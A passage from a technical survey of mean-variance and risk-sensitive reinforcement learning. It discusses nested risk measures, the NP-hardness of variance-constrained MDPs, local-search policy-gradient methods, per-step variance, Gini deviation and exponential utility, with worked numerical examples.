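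Another response is to give up the variance of the total and choose a measure of risk that is consistent by construction. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, which they revised in November 2026, use nested risk measures. For costs Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the overall risk is

Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + ρ₂(Z₃ + …)),

where each ρ measures the risk of a single step. It could be the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, for example, or the mean plus a multiple of the average overshoot above it. When each ρ depends only on the current state and what may follow it, the measure is called a Markov risk measure, and some Markov policy is optimal.

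Ruszczyński and Zhang call a measure time-consistent if one plan is no riskier than another today whenever the two cost the same now and the first is no riskier in every situation that may follow. They cite a proof that time-consistent measures must have the nested form if they satisfy a few basic requirements, including monotonicity. Monotonicity means that a plan whose costs are never higher than another's cannot count as riskier.

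Monotonicity rules out refusing a sure gain. In the two-step example, the decision maker always accepts the 1, and gambles because even the worse total, 1, is better than 0. They act like the naive decision maker, but they planned to from the start.

Nested measures give up control over the distribution of the total, whose variance is 0.25 here. They can also be very cautious. Suppose each of ten fair coin tosses adds 0 or 1 to the total cost, and the measure is the average of the worst half of outcomes. It gives about 6.2 when applied once to the total, but 10 when applied at every step, and a total of 10 has a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

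Learning with such measures is difficult because they are not simple averages that a program can estimate from single observations. To address this, Ruszczyński and Zhang draw a small batch of N possible next states, apply a risk measure to the batch, and define the risk as the expected result. With N = 2, the risk of a step can be the expected value of the worse of two draws. For a cost that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, this gives 0.75, compared with a mean of 0.5.

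The method needs a simulator that can draw several next states from the same situation. Ruszczyński and Zhang also prove a bound on its regret, the total excess loss while it learns. The bound contains the factor Nᴴ⁻¹, where N is the batch size and H is the number of steps in the horizon. For batches of two and twelve steps, this factor is 2,048. They add that some exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general.

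### Hardness without inconsistency

A problem can be NP-hard without being time-inconsistent, so the two properties need not both come from the squared mean in the variance. To see this, suppose the decision maker minimizes E[W²].

1. Backward induction on augmented states treats W² like any other final reward. The policy it finds is optimal from every augmented state, so no later self wants to deviate.
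2. Now take the MDP from the proof of Theorem 3, in which a coin toss either ends the run at 0 or leads to a list of integers that the decision maker gains or loses one by one. If the list splits into two groups with equal sums, the lowest E[W²] is 0. If it doesn't, W² is at least 1 whenever the run continues, so E[W²] is at least 1/2.
3. A polynomial-time algorithm for minimizing E[W²] could therefore tell which lists split. The problem is NP-hard, even though it is time-consistent.

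The squared mean in the variance may still add its own difficulty. With integer rewards, backward induction finds the lowest E[W²] exactly in pseudopolynomial time, but Mannor and Tsitsiklis found no exact pseudopolynomial-time algorithm for the problem with a variance limit.

A problem can also be time-inconsistent without being hard to solve. The precommitted portfolio, for example, is given by a formula. Equilibrium policies are easy to compute when the score is the mean minus a fixed multiple of the variance. The reward collected so far adds the same amount to every possible total, which leaves the variance unchanged, so it doesn't affect a later self's choice. A planner therefore needs only the mean and variance of the remaining reward from each state at each time, and backward induction finds these in polynomial time. In the MDP from Theorem 3, the resulting policy gains every integer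 in the list, whether or not the list can be split into two parts with equal sums.

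## How reinforcement learning responded: local search or another measure of risk

The learning methods in this section evaluate a policy once, from the start, as precommitment does, so the hardness result is relevant to all of them. The model's probabilities are also usually unknown, which makes the problem harder. Some researchers kept the variance of the total reward as their measure of risk and settled for a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Others chose a measure of risk that is easier to optimize.

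### Improving a policy in small steps

Tamar and colleagues give the hardness result as their reason for local search. Since the best policy seems hard to find even with a known model, they look for a locally optimal one. Their policy picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and on adjustable parameters. The algorithm repeatedly shifts the parameters a little in the direction that most improves

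E[W] − m · max(0, Var(W) − v)²,

where v is the variance limit and m is a large weight. The second term is zero while the policy respects the limit and grows quickly once it doesn't.

The earlier example with actions a and b shows how this works and how it can fail. Action b has mean 1 and variance 1, action a always pays 0, and the variance limit is 1/2. With m = 10, the objective is highest when the policy picks b with probability 0.32. The variance is then 0.54, slightly over the limit, and a larger m brings it closer to the limit. But always picking b is also a local optimum. A search that starts with a probability above about 0.95 climbs to 1, where the variance is 1, twice the limit.

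If the model is known, the program can find the direction of improvement exactly by differentiating the equation for the variance. Otherwise it has to estimate the direction from sampled runs. For each run, let z be the sum, over all steps, of the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. Moving the parameters along z makes the run's actions more likely. Then

gradient of the mean = E[W z],
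gradient of the variance = E[W² z] − 2 E[W] E[W z].

Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of b to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ = 0, so both actions are equally likely. Then z is 1/2 after b and −1/2 after a. If b gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, W is 2 in a quarter of the runs and 0 in the rest. The average of W z is 1/4 and the average of W² z is 1/2, so the gradient of the variance is 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4.

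A single run can't give an unbiased estimate of the product E[W] E[W z], so Tamar and colleagues keep running averages of the mean and variance and change the policy more slowly than these averages adapt. They prove that the policy parameters converge to a local optimum of the objective, under conditions on its smoothness and on the step sizes.

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated investor who starts with all the money in a liquid asset with a fixed interest rate. At each step, the investor may move a fixed fraction of the money into a second asset. This asset's rate switches at random between high and low, it may default, and the investor can't sell it for several steps. The reward is the logarithm of each step's return. A policy trained without a variance limit took more risk and gained more than one trained with a limit of 20. A third policy, trained to maximize the mean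 divided by the standard deviation (the Sharpe ratio), almost never bought the risky asset. They suggest that other measures might be more prudent than this ratio.

The policies changed with the criterion as expected, but the experiment doesn't show how close they were to optimal. They also couldn't take the total reward so far into account, so they couldn't compensate for earlier good or bad luck.

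Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, extended local search to problems where later rewards count for less. The gradient of the variance is harder to estimate in these problems because it involves the gradient of the expected reward from every state. Their algorithm estimates it by simulating the policy twice, once with its current parameters and once with all of them shifted slightly at random, and comparing the results. It also adjusts the weight on the variance as it learns, raising the weight while the variance is above the limit. In a simulation of traffic signals, congestion varied less but was higher on average than with ordinary learning.

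### Which approximations the theorem rules out

Tamar and colleagues also write that Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed that some variance problems are "not even approximable", which is true for one kind of approximation but not for another.

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a policy whose variance is at most 100 times the lowest possible, or within any other fixed factor of it. Such an algorithm would have to find a zero-variance policy whenever one existed, because any multiple of zero is zero. It could then decide whether a list of integers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem. For Markov policies, the argument works even if every reward is −1, 0 or 1.

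If the target mean has some slack, the 2011 approximation algorithms can find a solution in polynomial time with an additive error of a fixed fraction of K², the square of the largest reward. An investor who can accept an error of that size can still have a global guarantee.

### Guessing the mean

Xia and Yu also accept a local optimum, but their method takes larger steps and needs a known model. It alternates between guessing the mean y and finding the best policy for that guess. To find that policy, it tracks the reward still needed to reach y as part of the state. At the end of the run, it subtracts c times the square of the amount still needed.

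For a fixed policy, the score as a function of y is a downward-opening parabola that peaks at the policy's mean. The best score at each y is the upper edge of these parabolas, and this edge can have several peaks. Each round of the method moves y to the peak of the current parabola and then switches to whichever parabola is highest there. It can therefore stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

Xia and Yu prove that there is only one peak under two conditions:

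- **Convexity:** states and actions are real numbers or vectors, and any mixture of two allowed state-action pairs is also allowed. The set of actions is closed and bounded.
- **Linearity:** the next state and the reward are linear in the current state and action, though chance may affect the coefficients.

The first condition excludes the MDP in the hardness proof, where the decision maker must gain or lose the full value of each integer. If they could choose any amount in between, such as any number from −3 to 3 for the integer 3, they could choose 0 every time and have zero variance.

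In their portfolio example, an investor with a wealth of 1 divides it among three risky assets and a riskless one over four periods, with c = 2. The method reached the global optimum from all five first guesses (2, 5, 10, 12 and 20), with a mean final wealth of about 10.1. This result agrees with a formula that Li and Ng derived in 2000. The formula also shows that there is only one peak, even though the problem sets no bound on borrowing and so doesn't strictly meet the first condition. The example is unrealistic, because under the formula the investor begins by putting about 26 times their wealth into risky assets, almost all of it borrowed.

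The second example is a queue over four steps. New work arrives with probability 1/2 at each step, and the operator pays both to process work and to keep it waiting. The initial workload was between 4 and 6, which kept the queue from emptying or overflowing, so the problem stayed linear. The method again found the global optimum every time.

The third example, managing an inventory, violates the convexity condition because stock comes in whole units. The manager can hold up to ten units, and demand in each of ten periods is a random number from 0 to 10. Xia and Yu tried five first guesses for each initial stock. With an initial stock of 0 to 4, every guess led to the global optimum. With an initial stock of 5 to 10, some guesses led to local optima whose scores were close to that of the global optimum.

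They knew the best scores because they had also tried every y from −300 to 400 in steps of 0.1. This search comes within 0.005 of the optimum, by the bound given earlier for evenly spaced guesses. The hardness theorem is therefore no practical obstacle for an inventory of this size.

The inventory results also show that the criterion can, strangely, rate a manager as worse off for having free stock. Starting with ten units instead of none raises the mean from 54.4 to 74.0, but it also raises the variance from 67.35 to 131.65, so the score falls from −80.3 to −189.3.

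Xia and Yu contribute a fast local method and conditions under which it finds the global optimum. They describe their work as the first to solve this long-standing problem in the MDP literature, but that is too strong, because Mannor and Tsitsiklis had already used the augmented state and given approximations with global guarantees in 2011.

### The variance of a single step

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the variance of the total with the per-step variance, which Bisi and colleagues had proposed for this setting in 2020. Pick one step of a run at random, with earlier steps more likely, and let R be its reward. The per-step variance is Var(R). If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, then

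Var(W) ≤ Var(R) / (1 − γ)².

A low per-step variance therefore bounds the variance of the total, but often very loosely. If each reward is −1 or 1, decided by an independent fair coin toss, and γ = 0.99, the variance of the total is about 50, while the bound is 10,000.

The per-step variance is easier to optimize because it squares only one reward at a time, so the program doesn't have to track the running total. Mean-variance policy iteration alternates between two steps. It sets y to the mean of R under the current policy, and then solves an ordinary planning problem in which each reward r becomes

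r − c r² + 2c r y.

Each round improves the score or leaves it the same. Any standard learning method can carry out the second step, including ones that reuse data from earlier policies.

Zhang and colleagues combined this with TD3, then a leading method for controlling simulated robots, and tested it on eight tasks with random noise in the robots' movements. They judged the trained robots by the mean of their total reward minus the variance of that total. The new method beat ordinary TD3 on six of the eight tasks. For a hopping robot, it lowered the variance by 71% and the mean by only 3%. For a four-legged robot, it lowered the variance by 96% but the mean by 53%. Smaller rewards explain only part of that 96% drop in variance, because scaling every total down by 53% would lower the variance by 78%.

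Methods that used the variance of the total, including that of Tamar and colleagues, learned almost nothing on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the term W² z makes their gradient estimates too noisy. These methods also couldn't reuse old data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the measure of risk. Another method based on per-step variance, but without TD3, beat ordinary TD3 on only three of the eight tasks.

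Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, object that per-step variance measures the wrong thing, because it is positive whenever fixed rewards differ from step to step, even though their total has no variance. In their maze, a safe route gives a reward of −1 on each of ten steps and then a positive reward at the goal. The total is certain, but the per-step variance is 10 when the goal reward is 10 and about 36 when it is 20.

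The modified rewards can also make a program less likely to reach its goal. With c = 0.1, a goal reward of 20 and a program that hasn't found the goal yet (so y = −1), the goal's modified reward is 20 − 40 − 4 = −24, while an ordinary step's is −0.9. When Luo and colleagues raised the goal reward from 20 to 40, mean-variance policy iteration no longer found the safe route. Methods based on the variance of the total also did worse, because they square the total reward. Per-step variance did better when the randomness came from one region of the environment, and in three robot tasks of this kind, mean-variance policy iteration learned to avoid that region.

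They propose using the Gini deviation of the total reward, which is half the expected absolute difference between the totals of two independent runs. The variance is half the expected *squared* difference, so multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the Gini deviation by ten and the variance by a hundred. In a simulated moon landing where one side of the landing area gave an extra random reward, the Gini method learned to land, mostly on the side without the random reward, while the variance-based methods failed to learn to land reliably.

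The Gini deviation is less sensitive than variance to rare disasters. A loss of 1,000 with probability 0.001 and a fair coin toss between 0 and 4 both have a Gini deviation of about 1, but their variances are 999 and 4. The proof of Theorem 3 also shows that minimizing the Gini deviation is NP-hard, because the deviation is zero exactly when the total is certain. Luo and colleagues likewise use local search.

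### A proof of global optimality

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Deep RL*, prove that a learning algorithm with neural networks finds a globally optimal policy under a variance limit. They credit the 2011 paper with proving that finding an exact optimal policy under such a limit is NP-hard. The two results are compatible because Zhong and colleagues limit the long-run per-step variance.

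Suppose the process in the hardness proof uses the list (3, 1, 2) and restarts after every run. Gaining 3 and losing 3 both add 9 to the sum of squared rewards, so the choice affects only the mean. The per-step variance is therefore lowest when the decision maker gains every integer or loses every integer, whether or not the list splits. In general, the mean and the mean square of R are linear in the frequencies of states and actions. With a known finite model, a linear program can therefore check in polynomial time whether a given mean is achievable with per-step variance within a given limit.

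The proof also relies on strong assumptions. Zhong and colleagues assume that for some penalty weight c, the best policy under the variance limit also maximizes the mean minus c times the variance. This assumption fails if actions a and b are available at every step and the limit is 1/2, because the best policy then randomizes and, as before, no value of c makes it optimal. The guarantee also requires the width of the networks to grow at least with the ninth power of the number of training rounds.

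### Exponential utility

An older alternative is to maximize

−(1/β) log E[e^(−βW)],

where β > 0 sets the aversion to risk. For small β, this is close to E[W] − (β/2) Var(W). Suppose the total is 0 or 10 with equal chance. With β = 0.01, both expressions give about 4.875. With β = 1, the first gives 0.69 and the second −7.5, so the approximation is useless.

Backward induction works for exponential utility because e^(−βW) is a product with one factor for each step. Rewards already collected multiply the expectation by a constant, which doesn't change which action is best. The planner therefore doesn't need the running total, and some Markov policy is optimal. In the journal version, Mannor and Tsitsiklis write that the difficulty of mean-variance problems "does provide some support for using a surrogate criterion" such as exponential utility.

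Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh agree that learning algorithms for exponential utility are much easier to design, but object that the user has to choose β. People more often know how much variance they can accept than how they would trade it against the mean. As with the variance penalty, trying many values of β doesn't solve this problem, because the best policy under a variance limit may have to randomize. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh conclude that the two criteria suit different problems.

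Using exponential utility as a surrogate also changes the objective. Like any utility that increases with the total, it never favors refusing a sure gain, which suits an investor but not a manufacturer who wants uniform parts. The hardness of mean-variance optimization is a good reason to use exponential utility only when that utility also describes the user's goal reasonably well.

### What later researchers took from the theorem

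Sobel had already shown in 1982 why standard dynamic programming fails for the variance. The 2011 theorem added that no other method can solve every case efficiently unless P equals NP. Tamar and colleagues distinguish these two points, and they are the clearest example of researchers who say the theorem shaped their approach. But Mannor was one of those colleagues, so this is weak evidence that the theorem influenced others.

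Sobel's point was enough to lead other researchers to the same approach. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh mention that computing optimal risk-sensitive policies is often intractable, but they justify local search by the variance's lack of monotonicity. Luo and colleagues state that the mean-variance objective is NP-hard in general and give the lack of monotonicity as the main reason. This mixes up the two results, since minimizing E[W²] is also NP-hard even though backward induction on the augmented state works for it.

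Zhong and colleagues report the theorem correctly, but their method doesn't depend on it. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2011 paper only in a list of works that use variance. They say exactly minimizing the variance of the total reward is usually intractable in complicated environments, but their detailed argument for per-step variance is about noisy gradients and the reuse of data. Xia and Yu study almost the same problem as the 2011 paper but don't cite it.

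In these papers, the theorem mostly served to justify local search and had little effect on the design of the algorithms. None of the learning methods builds on the 2011 approximation algorithms, which need a known model and a table of running totals.
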